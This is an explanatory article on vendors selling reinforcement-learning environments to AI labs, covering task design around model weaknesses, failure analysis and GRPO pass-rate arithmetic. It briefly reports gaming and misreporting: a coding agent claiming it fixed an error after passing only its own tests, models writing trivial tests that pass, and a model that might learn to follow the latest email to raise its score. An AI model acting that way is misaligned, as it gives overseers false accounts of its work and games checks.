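# Selling simulated learning environments to AI labs: how vendors design tasks around what models cannot yet do

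## What is sold, who sells it and what labs do with it

An RL environment is a simulated setting, such as a copy of an office application, a software project or the files of an invented company, in which an AI model practises work and receives a score. RL stands for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task many times and a training program adjusts it towards the attempts that scored higher. The labs, which are the companies that train the largest models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others), build some environments themselves and buy others from outside vendors. The trade took shape after OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024. Most vendors keep their products closed and sell them under exclusive contracts, so outsiders can rarely examine what a lab has bought.

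Much of the public knowledge about this market comes from one set of interviews, which Barber and Denain reported in January 2026 in a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups, leading labs and newer, smaller labs, nine on calls and nine by text or email. The sample is thin, the quotations are anonymous, and the piece gives Barber and Denain's own views rather than Epoch AI's. They also expected the market to look quite different within a year, and most of that year has passed. The interviews are useful because they include both buyers and sellers, unlike the company announcements that make up most of the other evidence.

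### A pivot table, from prompt to score

One of Barber and Denain's examples is a clone of Excel. The environment consists of the cloned program, the files in it, the actions open to the model (clicking a cell, typing a formula, opening a menu) and the rules by which each action changes the sheet. A task adds a prompt and a grader to the environment. In this example, the prompt asks the model to make a pivot table of revenue by region from a sheet of raw data, and the grader is a program that compares the finished table with a reference answer.

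An attempt is one complete try at a task, including the record of everything the model did (the technical literature says "rollout" or "trajectory"). When the attempt ends, the grader returns a score, the environment goes back to its starting state and the model tries again on the same data. Scale AI, one of the larger vendors, presents this resetting as a product feature, along with graders that check for real changes in the system and not only for plausible text. A model that says it has finished a pivot table but hasn't made one should therefore score zero. The training algorithm compares the scored attempts and changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that whatever worked becomes more likely. This requires some attempts to succeed and others to fail, so vendors watch pass rates closely.

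Few jobs end in a single correct table. For a software task, the grader may be a set of tests that the repaired program must pass. For a legal memo, it may be a rubric, a written list of criteria, each worth points, that another model uses to score the memo.

Vendors and researchers use terms such as "environment" loosely. In the talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Foody, chief executive of the vendor Mercor, divides the package into worlds (the messages, slides and documents of a project), apps (clones of programs such as Salesforce) and tasks, and treats the grader as part of the task. Researchers trained in classical RL include the scoring rule in the environment. One clone of an office program can carry hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often holds only one, because a software project is easy to set up in a given state. The same number of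 environments from two vendors may therefore represent very different amounts of work.

### Three uses for the same package

A lab that owns the spreadsheet package can use it to train a model with RL, as described above. It can also use the package as an evaluation, leaving the model unchanged and counting how often it succeeds. A published evaluation is called a benchmark. Or the lab can collect the successful attempts and train a model to imitate them, a method called supervised fine-tuning.

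Most of the demand is for RL. An employee of one environment start-up guessed that requests for RL outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. A model can learn by imitation from a single good attempt, while RL needs several attempts with different scores, so imitation suits work in which good attempts are easy to produce but a dependable grader is hard to write. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the leaders tend to favour imitation because large RL systems are difficult to run and adding examples to a training mix is easy.

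An environment can also keep yielding training data after the run for which a lab bought it. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a market analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that labs feed records of earlier runs into later stages of training and reuse cloned websites for future models. Vendors often cannot tell how much of this happens. Asked whether customers were collecting model attempts or doing RL, one founder replied that the question would be "pretty hard to answer". The estimate of 10 or 20 to one describes what labs ask for, which may differ from how they use what they buy.

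### Why a test costs more than a lesson

An evaluation and a training environment both consist of a prompt, a setting and a grader. Niederman, Yang and Erdil make this point in *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* and explain why labs still buy the two differently. All three work at Mechanize, a vendor that focuses on software engineering.

In training, an algorithm learns from the scores, but inefficiently, so it needs a very large number of tasks. The tasks must also be varied, because a model trained repeatedly on a few will not carry the skill over to others. A typical RL run uses each task perhaps a couple of times, though each use may involve many parallel attempts. In an evaluation, a researcher uses the scores to decide which training method to keep or how to set its parameters. Researchers have little time, and they can draw conclusions from far fewer cases, provided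 the cases are clean.

Labs also run evaluations much more often than the public sees. For each model it releases, a lab may have hundreds of internal versions, or checkpoints, and its staff need scores on those too, since any change to the training could have made the model worse. Neighbouring checkpoints differ only slightly, so Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, expects a lab to run each evaluation task dozens of times. In an evaluation of 200 tasks with one attempt at each, chance alone gives the overall pass rate a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points. With 30 attempts at each task, the error falls to about 0.65 points or less, which is just small enough to detect a real gain of two points between checkpoints.

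Training still uses more computing than testing over a whole collection of tasks, but testing uses more per task, and a lab that spends heavily on running a task has reason to pay for a good one. Erdil compares cheap evaluation data to cheap tyres on an expensive car. Published figures show how much larger training collections can be. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, used 24,667 coding tasks to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel, while a benchmark of company-acquisition work that the vendor Halluminate published in August 2026 has 88 problems. The comparison is rough because the fields differ, but the training set is more than 100 times as large.

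### From hand-labelled data to simulated offices

Labs bought training data long before they bought environments. Foody dates the modern market from 2020, when large numbers of low-paid workers wrote example answers for models to copy or picked the better of two responses. Labs used those picks in a form of reinforcement learning that moved the model towards answers people preferred, but it involved little use of tools and no simulated workplace. Foody says that heading into 2024, demand shifted to lawyers, doctors, bankers and software engineers who could judge harder work.

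OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which described a model trained by large-scale RL whose performance kept improving with more RL. On that year's AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one try each, against 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. Barber and Denain, who date the current wave from o1's release, say the training tasks were mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

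According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so for about 18 months the gains in its flagship models came from training after the base model was finished. The earlier stage of training could draw on text from the internet, but there was no comparable stock of gradable tasks. Somebody had to make them, which helps explain the later demand.

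Search environments came before copies of office software. Agents (models that act through tools) that write research reports needed only a search engine and a rubric, so experts could prepare tasks without filling any applications with data. During 2025 the labs turned to the programs people use at work, and vendors began cloning them. Scale AI entered the field that September, according to *Scale AI expands into RL environments for AI agents* (Çelebi, 2025). The same month, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By February 2026, Scale AI said that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. That figure comes from an announcement of its own environment product and gives no total, so it suggests a shift toward environments but is little evidence of the size of the business.

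People now write fewer of the answers that models copy, and spend the time on tasks, background documents and rubrics instead. Investors like to describe this change as a move away from human labour. "Instead of depending primarily on human-annotated data, models are learning through interaction," Marco Mascorro of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz told Fortune (2026), after his firm had backed the environment builder Deeptune. Foody, however, says Mercor's experts work 2.5 million hours in a single quarter, and that the figure is rising. Both men have a commercial interest in their claims, but the two claims are consistent with this shift in what people work on.

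### The vendors

Specialist start-ups are the most numerous vendors. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 in January 2026, almost all of them at the earliest stage of funding, with fewer than 20 employees and between one and three customers. The start-ups tend to divide by profession. Mechanize works on software engineering. Halluminate covers finance; *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports its chief executive's statement that four of the top five American labs with closed models were paying customers. According to *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026), Plato pays people in customer support, accounting, human resources and similar jobs to recreate their work as simulations, which labs use to train and test agents. Bespoke Labs simulates whole firms instead of single applications; *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina,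 2026) lists codebases, logs, support tickets, email and Slack threads among the contents.

The expert-labour firms, such as Mercor, Surge, Turing and Scale AI, began by recruiting people to label data or judge answers, and added environments when their customers asked for more than labels. Their advantage is staffing. One founder told Barber and Denain that "they have the guys", and a lab that suddenly wants thousands of tasks in a new field can get them faster from these firms than by hiring. Such a firm may lack the software in which the tasks take place. Mercor dealt with that in July 2026 by agreeing to buy Deeptune, whose engineers had recreated hundreds of business applications. In *Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, Foody (2026) says that Mercor's experts write the tasks and graders, and Deeptune builds the programs. Mercor was already one of Deeptune's customers.

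The tasks a lab buys are a fair guide to what its next model is meant to do, so a lab choosing a vendor also considers whether a competitor could learn what it orders. Scale AI was among the largest data contractors to the labs until 2025, when Meta, which trains its own models, absorbed most of it. According to Kourabi and Patel, several other labs then largely stopped using Scale AI because they did not want Meta to learn which data they were ordering.

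Andon Labs entered the market by building evaluations. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast episode, its founders said that they began with unpublished tests of dangerous capabilities and that Anthropic was an early customer. They built tests they believed in, put them on a server and let the lab use them for free until it decided they were worth paying for. The firm is best known for Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. In the current version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model handles stock, prices, suppliers and daily fees for a simulated year, and the headline score is an average over five runs.

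Every vendor also competes with its customers, because labs have their own teams for this work. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing". A lab that builds its own environments avoids paying the vendor's margin, keeps its training priorities private and, in a field such as AI research, may know the work better than any outsider. OpenAI was assembling an in-house data team at the start of 2026. Anthropic relied more on outside vendors, and Kourabi and Patel believe that it was buying from more than a dozen environment firms, probably in the hope that competition would lower prices. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so unlike vendors it does not need to clone them.

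### Paying for what the model lacks

Most of these firms work on the premise that labs will pay for training on what their models cannot yet do reliably. If the model already makes the pivot table every time, all its attempts earn the same score and RL has nothing to reinforce. Vendors therefore look for tasks that models fail. Halluminate gave its 88 acquisition tasks to seven leading models, and the best averaged 51%. Agents left out required changes, chose the wrong method of analysis or relied on instructions that a later email had replaced. Shao describes the company's business as finding such shortfalls and building training environments that target them.

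Alterra Labs, a New York start-up, does the same in medicine. Its founder, Akash Kapoor, says models can learn to operate clinical software and still lack judgement about when to leave a patient alone (Shao, 2026, *Alterra Labs announces $12.5 million seed round*). Clinicians' verdicts on those decisions become the scoring criteria for training.

Foody argues against having a lab's own model invent the missing tasks to save money, because a model cannot reliably mark work beyond its own ability. A model asked to write the criteria for its own mistakes might get half of them right, he says, and training on the other half would be hopeless. Foody runs a company that supplies human experts, so he benefits from this argument, but he also names exceptions. Mathematics has its own clean checks, an attacking agent can test a defending one in cyber defence, and a weaker model can learn from tasks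 that a stronger one writes.

To be worth buying, a task that a model fails must lie near the edge of what the model can do. Erdil gives the example of asking a language model to pick up the microphone in front of him, which would be useless because the model would score zero. Designing tasks around what models cannot yet do fits RL well but imitation less well, since some model must already succeed at a task before there is anything to copy. A lab that tests every checkpoint for damage also has a use for tasks its model usually passes, because a fall in the score can be a sign of damage.

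## Finding work that current models fail

To find a capability gap, a vendor chooses work that people already pay for, tries the best models on it, reviews what they did and sorts the failures by cause. It then builds a family of tasks around each recurring cause. Much of the effort goes into ruling out failures that the model didn't cause. Vendors describe this procedure in pieces, in interviews and benchmark announcements, because their commercial work is confidential. Researchers at Stanford have published a more explicit version, in which models do most of the searching for gaps.

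### Choosing the work

One starting point is how much an industry spends on a type of work. Pereyra (2026), explaining why the legal-software company Harvey had extended its benchmark to company acquisitions, put the cost of due diligence, the buyer's inspection of a company before the purchase, at 1–4% of a deal's value. On about $4.8 trillion of deals in 2025, that comes to between $50 billion and $200 billion a year. Much of the money pays for people to read through a virtual data room, an online store of the company's legal and financial records. The estimate covers the whole job, including parts that no buyer would leave to a model, so it is more useful for explaining why the field is attractive than for predicting revenue.

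Vendors can also start from the consequences of a mistake. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten coding tasks from private software that operating companies have licensed to the firm. In one, a billing service sends every invoice without tax. The model has to find out how each business on the platform settles its tax, leave exempt customers alone, query the right outside tax service and file each sale afterwards. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate across the ten tasks, 38.8%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%. Each model tried each task eight times, so they succeeded on 31 and 27 of 80 attempts, respectively. That difference is too small to rank the two models, but both clearly fail most of the time.

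Valuable work also tends to be confidential. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models read private-equity spreadsheets, but it uses synthetic ones because investment firms keep their data rooms closed. According to Foody, Mercor has lawyers from large firms write up a project they worked on and outline its data room, including file sizes. Specific Labs argues that tasks written by experts, however well designed, are never the exact jobs that engineers in real companies face. The firm sells an alternative to expert-written tasks, but its objection is reasonable because an invented data room contains only the kinds of mess that its author thought of.

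### Trying the models on it

In the discussion with Niederman and colleagues, Erdil advises using the model for real work, noticing where the result disappoints, and then asking how a program could have measured the shortfall. The microphone task fails at the start of this process because it requires physical handling, which a model that works only with text can't attempt, however much it practices. A gap is useful only if the model has the inputs and outputs it needs to attempt the work. The next section uses pass rates to discuss how close the model must come to succeeding.

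The tasks that are useful to vendors change as models improve. A year or so before that discussion, a vendor could take a specific request from a public software project, along with the project's own tests, and models would often fail. Erdil gives the example of raising a password field's maximum length from 8 characters to 16. Current models handle instructions like that, so Mechanize looks for tasks that leave something for the model to work out. He and Niederman describe models as weak at designing APIs, the rules by which other programs use a service. An API design can be short, but a good one depends on what its users will need, and models tend to produce designs that resemble those in their training data.

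Vendors can also look for work that models complete but do poorly. Snorkel AI, a data company, reports two success rates on its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench. The basic rate counts solutions that work, and the "tasteful" rate also factors in a judge's score for taste and the design preferences in each task's rubric. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, July 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest basic rate, 56.8%, but a tasteful rate of only 15.9%, while Fable 5 scored 46.5% and 29.1%. GPT-5.5 therefore lost almost three-quarters of its successes when taste counted, and Fable 5 lost a little over a third. If the judge's taste is sound, a vendor could reasonably offer OpenAI and Anthropic different tasks from the same field, since gaps depend on the model as much as on the kind of work.

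### Reading the attempts and sorting the failures

A score doesn't show why a model failed. *You never spend time with your model and we can ALL tell*, a guide by Auriel, an engineer who has worked on Google's Gemini models, describes a coding agent that had to fix an error caused by slashes in variable names. The agent reported that it had removed the error, and its work passed all the tests it had written but failed the reference tests. Someone who read the 185-message record could see that the agent had checked its work against its own misunderstanding.

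Auriel needs about 90 minutes to read ten attempts. At that pace, reading one attempt by each of seven models at each of the 88 tasks in Halluminate's benchmark would take more than 90 hours, and attempts at financial work may well be longer. This is one reason vendors want software to do some of the reading.

When a model fails a task, Auriel first asks whether a person with the same files, tools and instructions could have done it. If not, the fault lies in the environment or the harness (the software connecting the model to it), and training on the task would penalise the model for something it couldn't have done. Auriel also checks whether successful attempts earned their scores, because a shortcut may hide a gap. A training gap becomes plausible when five or more attempts at the same type of task go wrong at the same decision. Even then, Auriel recommends checking that the model had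 the information it needed and trying extra instructions before retraining.

Some failures come from missing information rather than a weakness in the model, and recognizing them requires knowledge of the business. Auriel describes a support agent that handles a refund exactly as the policy requires, without a record that the customer has already received part of the money through a channel the agent cannot access. More training on refunds would not help, because the agent needs to be connected to the refund history.

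Safeguards can also make a model look less capable than it is. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the model often refused tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, so the testers let two older Claude models take over when it did. On SRE Bench, the older models took over in 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.9% with their answers included and 10.7% if every such task counted as a failure. A vendor that mistook the lower score for a lack of skill might build training tasks for work that Anthropic had deliberately made the model decline.

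Faulty graders, covered in a later section, also create false gaps. But it is possible to be too suspicious of a benchmark. In May 2026, *Introducing GBA Eval* (Yang, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2026) cited flat or falling scores on parts of Mercor's coding benchmark APEX-SWE, while users saw models improving, as a sign that public benchmarks understated progress. A month later, Fable 5 scored 65.5% on APEX-SWE, compared with 45.3% for Opus 4.8 (Mercor, *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead*, 2026). The benchmark may still have defects, but at least some of the apparent ceiling came from work that the earlier models could not do.

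### Due diligence: instructions that change along the way

Halluminate's acquisition benchmark covers the kind of work that Pereyra priced. Practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed its tasks, basing them on anonymised private-equity transactions. The best of seven models averaged 51%, which could mean that it finished about half the tasks properly and is already useful for some of them, or that it half-finished every task and leaves a professional to check everything.

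In one task Shao describes, the agent has to redline (mark changes in) a statement of work, a contract document that sets out what a supplier will deliver. It works from a data room of 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads and notes from four meetings. The terms of the deal change during the correspondence, so the agent must find the latest instruction on each point. It must also leave the provisions that nobody meant to change as they are.

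Across the benchmark, models repeatedly missed changes, used the wrong methods and followed outdated instructions. Shao sums this up as trouble carrying instructions through to the final document, which is a more useful diagnosis for a vendor than "models are weak at finance". An agent may understand every clause of the contract and still produce a bad redline because it followed Tuesday's email and missed Thursday's, and more training in contract law would do little to fix that.

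Halluminate turns such failure types into RL environments, but it has not published how. With the outdated emails, for example, a vendor could keep the same data room and vary the correspondence. In one task a later message could replace a price, in another it could replace only the payment date, and in a third it could come from somebody with no authority to change the deal. Some tasks should contain no change, because otherwise a model could raise its score by learning to follow whichever email came last, which would make it dangerous in a real transaction. The grader can check particular clauses of the finished document, so the vendor can turn one observed weakness into many related tasks with definite answers.

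A vendor would design separate tasks for choosing a method of analysis and for keeping track of emails. Choosing a method takes professional judgement and may have little to do with tracking emails. If every task required both skills, a failed attempt would give little indication of which one the model needed to practise.

### An emulator that boots and then breaks

GBA Eval, which Mechanize published in May 2026, consists of one very large task. A model has 24 hours to write a Game Boy Advance emulator from scratch. The emulator is a program that must imitate this handheld Nintendo console closely enough to run its software. The model must write the emulator in the programming language Rust and compile it to WebAssembly, a format that web browsers can run.

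Yang and colleagues explain that the console suits automatic grading because it has no source of randomness. The same button presses in the same game always produce the same pictures. For its tests, Mechanize recorded sequences of presses, such as a playthrough of a game's first few levels. The grader feeds each sequence to the model's emulator and to Mesen2, an emulator known for its accuracy, and compares their output on every frame. According to Epoch AI, these replay tests carry the most weight in the overall score. The rest comes from sound tests and from programs that exercise particular parts of the hardware.

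The models could run the reference emulator with any game and any inputs, so they could have written realistic tests. Niederman and colleagues report that most models instead wrote tests that started the game and pressed no buttons. More capable models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, might press A to get past the opening menu, but none played a game. The models' emulators typically booted well but performed poorly once play began.

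The tests the models wrote point to a habit that could affect almost any software, whereas the low replay scores alone would have suggested only that models write inaccurate emulators. Erdil gives the everyday example of a pop-up window with a text box. A user drags the mouse to select some text and releases the button just outside the window. The model's code treats this as a click elsewhere, closes the pop-up and loses the text. An ordinary automated test that opens the window, enters text and presses save would still pass. Erdil thinks models behave this way because their training rewarded them for passing tests that are easy to write. This explanation fits what he has seen, but GBA Eval does not test it.

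Some of the shortfall also comes from the conditions of the task. In a complicated program, a few bugs appear immediately, but many others appear perhaps once in a million frames. Human developers find the rare ones by playing for many hours and collecting users' bug reports over months or years. A model with 24 hours and no users can't do that. But it could have played the first level and compared the results with the reference emulator, and it didn't. Vendors could build tasks that require the same kind of testing for forms, editors or booking pages, with graders that use the software in the untidy way people do.

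Yang and colleagues warn that rankings on GBA Eval may not match general software engineering ability, and results from one console can hardly establish a universal habit. The models they studied also now have successors. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 checks its own work better. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the company advises developers to drop the verification instructions they wrote for earlier models, because these make Opus 5 check too much. More checking would close this gap only if the model checks what a player would do. Such an improvement should appear in the replay results, which Epoch AI presents separately from the overall score.

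### Automating the diagnosis

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, April 2026) describes a system that reads a model's attempts, identifies what the failures have in common and writes a training environment for each cause. It defines a capability as one or more actions that some group of tasks cannot succeed without. A customer service agent, for example, must retrieve the right customer's record before it can correctly cancel a flight or change a seat.

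The system starts with a set of attempts that a benchmark has already marked as successes or failures. An analysing model reads the tool calls, their results and the final answers, and draws up a fixed list of capabilities that may be missing. It then goes back through every attempt and labels each capability as not needed, present or lacking. For each capability, TRACE calculates three quantities:

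- error rate in failures = failed attempts lacking the capability ÷ failed attempts that needed it
- error rate in successes = successful attempts lacking the capability ÷ successful attempts that needed it
- coverage = failed attempts lacking the capability ÷ all failed attempts

TRACE keeps a capability if its error rate is at least 20 percentage points higher in failed attempts than in successful ones and its coverage is at least 10%. Suppose that 100 attempts failed, 50 of them required the agent to check a condition before acting, and the agent skipped the check in 30 of those 50. The error rate in failed attempts is 60% (30 of 50) and the coverage is 30% (30 of 100). If the agent also skipped the check in 10% of the successful attempts that required it, the difference is 50 points and TRACE builds an environment for that capability. If it skipped the check in 55% of them, the difference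 is only five points, and skipping the check is a poor explanation for the failures.

The error rate in successes should be zero under Kang and colleagues' definition, since no attempt can succeed without a necessary action. A rate above zero means the analysing model mislabelled an attempt or was wrong about what the task required. Comparing failures with successes therefore partly checks the analysing model, which a list of failures alone could not do. TRACE also repeats the labelling several times and keeps only the capabilities that pass consistently. Each round takes about five minutes.

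The analysis was run ten times independently on τ²-Bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. Three causes of failure appeared in all ten runs: trouble finding and combining records in structured data, not completing every step of a task, and not checking preconditions. A fourth, imprecise use of tools, appeared in eight. This shows that the diagnosis is repeatable, but it could still be wrong, because a model could make the same mistake in every run.

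For each cause, another model writes a program that generates practice tasks. Each new random number produces a new customer, new database records and a matching correct solution, while the tools and company policies stay the same as in the benchmark. The grader compares the final database with the solution and checks what the agent told the customer. Kang and colleagues then used RL to train a separate adapter (a small set of additional weights) for each capability. For each new task, the original model chooses which adapter to switch on.

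Kang and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, on the 164 tasks of τ²-Bench.

| Method | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 32.9% |
| Imitation of varied public agent records | 32.3% |
| RL directly on the benchmark's environment | 37.8% |
| RL in general-purpose synthetic environments | 38.4% |
| The four capabilities described in the prompt, no training | 39.6% |
| One adapter, trained on one capability | 40.3% |
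| One adapter, trained on all four capabilities | 40.9% |
| Four adapters, one chosen for each task | 47.0% |

The full system solved 77 tasks, compared with 54 for the original model. On a second benchmark, ToolSandBox, perfect scores rose from 19 to 26 out of 129 after training on recovery from permission errors and from date and time errors. Choosing what to train on evidently helped, since the training methods used the same total number of steps, except for the single-capability adapter, which needed only a quarter as many.

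Two rows of the table complicate the case for selling environments this way. Describing the missing capabilities in the prompt produced nearly half of the full gain without any training, which supports Auriel's advice to try instructions first. And a single adapter trained on all four capabilities reached 40.9%, barely better than an adapter trained on one. Labs mostly want a single general model, so this may be the more relevant result for them. A lab training all the weights of a much larger model might do better, but the experiment can't show whether it would.

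### Whether a person has to find the gap

TRACE seems to contradict Foody's argument that a model cannot reliably mark work beyond its own ability. He compares a model judging its own slide deck to a student marking their own homework. He wants a human to decide what the task is and what counts as doing it well, but he gives models a large part in the rest of the process. They help fill the data rooms, and Mercor's experts use an AI assistant to ask questions about the record of an attempt and find where it went wrong.

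TRACE leaves that decision with humans too. People had already chosen the work, written the policies and supplied a grader for τ²-Bench, so the analysing model started with a grade for every attempt and only had to explain it. In the practice tasks, the program that generates the customer's records also produces the correct solution, so nobody has to judge an answer afterwards. Legal memos come with neither a grade nor a correct solution, so a model given fifty of them would first have to decide which were bad, and Foody's objection applies to that step. Qwen3-30B-A3B is also well behind the best models, so it may fall under Foody's exception for weaker models that learn from stronger ones.

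GBA Eval is a different sort of exception. Mechanize's engineers recorded the gameplay and designed the grader, but no expert has to judge each emulator, because Mesen2 supplies the right answer for every frame. Foody also counts code as an exception. He calls such exceptions rare, and they may cover few occupations, but they include mathematics and coding, where the current wave of RL began.

The evidence so far favours having people set the standard and models then read attempts, group the failures and produce more tasks, which they can do far faster than people. Foody's claim about setting the standard still holds, although his estimate that half of a model's criteria would be wrong is only an impression. A fair test of his claim, which Kang and colleagues did not attempt, would have a model find faults in ungraded professional work, build tasks from them and improve a model at least as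 strong as itself, with experts judging the outcome.

### Which gaps labs pay for

Vendors concentrate on gaps in model ability that are expensive for the lab's customers and easy to score. In *A World Model for Operations*, Beckett (2026) explains why coding is attractive from the perspective of a production engineer, someone who keeps live computer systems running. A program can compile code and run tests a million times, which gives reinforcement learning (RL) the signal it needs. In production engineering, a change can be correct in one respect and harmful in another, or work today and cause a breakdown next month, and engineers often find out through an incident. The work is valuable, but there is no easy way to reward it automatically when it is done well.

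Finance and law fall somewhere in between. Their products are documents and spreadsheets, which experts can score against a rubric, but those experts' time is expensive. Matt Streisfeld, whose firm Oak HC/FT led Halluminate's latest funding round, told Shao that finance offers a broad range of complex work, from banking to accounting, and that specialised environments will matter more as agents' assignments grow from hours to days. Vendors still have plenty to sell. In September 2026, Vals AI found that Fable 5.1 scored 85% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 6.7% on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark. The two scales are not comparable, but a score near the bottom of a scale leaves more room for training than one near the top.

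Work with other people gets much less attention. When Foody asks people what share of their tasks involves dealing with others, most say 60 or 70%. He estimates that about 1% of evaluations measure this. Both figures are impressions, but the gap would still be wide even if they were far off. Vendors usually get around the problem by representing colleagues through finished emails and meeting notes, as Halluminate's redlining task does. The agent has to read what colleagues said but can't ask them what they meant, and nobody interrupts it with a new priority.

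In its founding announcement, Mechanize said it meant to simulate coordinating with others and changing priorities after interruptions. This is difficult because live colleagues cost too much to put in an environment and simulated ones behave too much alike. Erdil says that hundreds of language models testing an app will all do the same few things unless somebody writes each of them different instructions, and then the variety comes from the writer. Real users do things nobody thought to specify. Without realistic people in the environment, a lab can't measure how well a model works with them and has little to train it on. Mechanize's *How to fully automate software engineering* adds that, as long as parts of an engineer's job remain ungraded, nobody can know whether an AI could do the job independently or would only save engineers time.

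Foody also says that agents mostly get no training on tasks longer than ten hours, and he wants tasks that would take a person 100 or even 1,000 hours. He says the two changes Mercor is thinking about most are these longer tasks and virtual co-workers. A 1,000-hour project would rarely involve only one person, so a vendor that builds long tasks will probably have to simulate colleagues too.

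## Setting the difficulty so that a model can learn

A task can expose a real weakness and still be useless for training, because RL needs some attempts to succeed and others to fail. Before selling a task, a vendor has a model try it many times and checks the pass rate. The right pass rate depends on how the training algorithm turns scores into changes in the model.

### How one success among failures becomes a signal

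Most published work on this question uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, often 8 or 16, and GRPO gives each attempt an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the actions in that attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

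Suppose that one of 16 attempts succeeds and scores 1, while the others score 0. The group mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the success gets an advantage of about +3.87 and each failure gets about −0.26. If eight of the 16 had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so each success is reinforced much more strongly when successes are rare. As Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Every Rollout Fails*, GRPO applies the same advantage to every action in an attempt, so a success in a long task also reinforces any mistakes the model made along the way.

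If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The lab has paid for 16 attempts, and the model has learned nothing from their scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of lessons from RL training, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the model.

Not all labs use GRPO in this form. *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (Brown, 2026) places it in a family of methods that subtract a baseline from the reward and may then rescale the result. Without the division by the standard deviation, the lone success above would get +0.94 and each failure −0.06, but if every attempt had the same score, each would still get zero.

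Rubrics that give partial credit make identical scores less common. Two legal memos that both fall short can score 40 and 55 points, and the model can learn from the difference. But dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies trivial differences. If 15 memos score 50 and one scores 51, the higher-scoring memo gets the same +3.87 as the lone success, even if the extra point was a grading error. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026), on the training of a small language model, similarly warns that when a model almost always passes a task, small grader errors can dominate the remaining signal and learning often stalls.

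### How often a group is mixed

If a model passes a task with probability p on each independent attempt, all n attempts in a group succeed with probability pⁿ and all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The group contains both outcomes the rest of the time:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass rate | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4% | 8% | 27% |
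| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 56% | 96% |

A typical RL run uses each task only a couple of times. If a model solves a task 2% of the time and attempts it in two groups of 16, it has slightly less than an even chance of learning anything from it. Groups of 64 raise that chance to 92%, but the lab pays for four times as many attempts.

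A fixed budget of attempts yields more learning signal when it is split into smaller groups. A lab that spends 1,024 attempts on tasks with a 2% pass rate can expect about 18 mixed groups, meaning groups with both successes and failures, if it uses groups of 16, but only about 12 if it uses groups of 64. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by training very small language models on a puzzle game. In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and the player must switch to another tool. In some versions, the models had rarely seen anyone switch in time.

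Before each RL run, the researchers calculated how many groups should contain at least one attempt that switched tools and won. A run had a 10% chance of learning to switch with 10 such groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80. With the same total number of attempts, nine of ten runs learned with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten learned with groups of 256. When the runs with groups of 256 repeated the same 400 problems eight times, all ten learned, so learning depended on the number of groups rather than the number of distinct problems.

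A lab couldn't apply the figure of 35 directly, because it changes with the training recipe and the largest of these models had only 85 million parameters. More generally, whether a success is too rare to learn from depends on the training budget. When the switch appeared in at most one of every 232 relevant decisions in the models' original training data, none of 90 runs learned it. At exactly one in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four to eight times the budget.

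### Pass@k and the thresholds buyers use

Researchers describe this kind of rare success with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For independent attempts with pass rate p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@1 is the pass rate.

Foody looks at the gap between pass@1 and pass@16. His ideal task is one that the model fails on a single try but gets right once or twice in 16. Such a task has a pass rate of roughly 6–12% and a pass@16 of 64–88%. If all 16 attempts fail, he considers it "sort of hopeless" to expect the model to learn from the task, though he adds that another 100 attempts might include one success.

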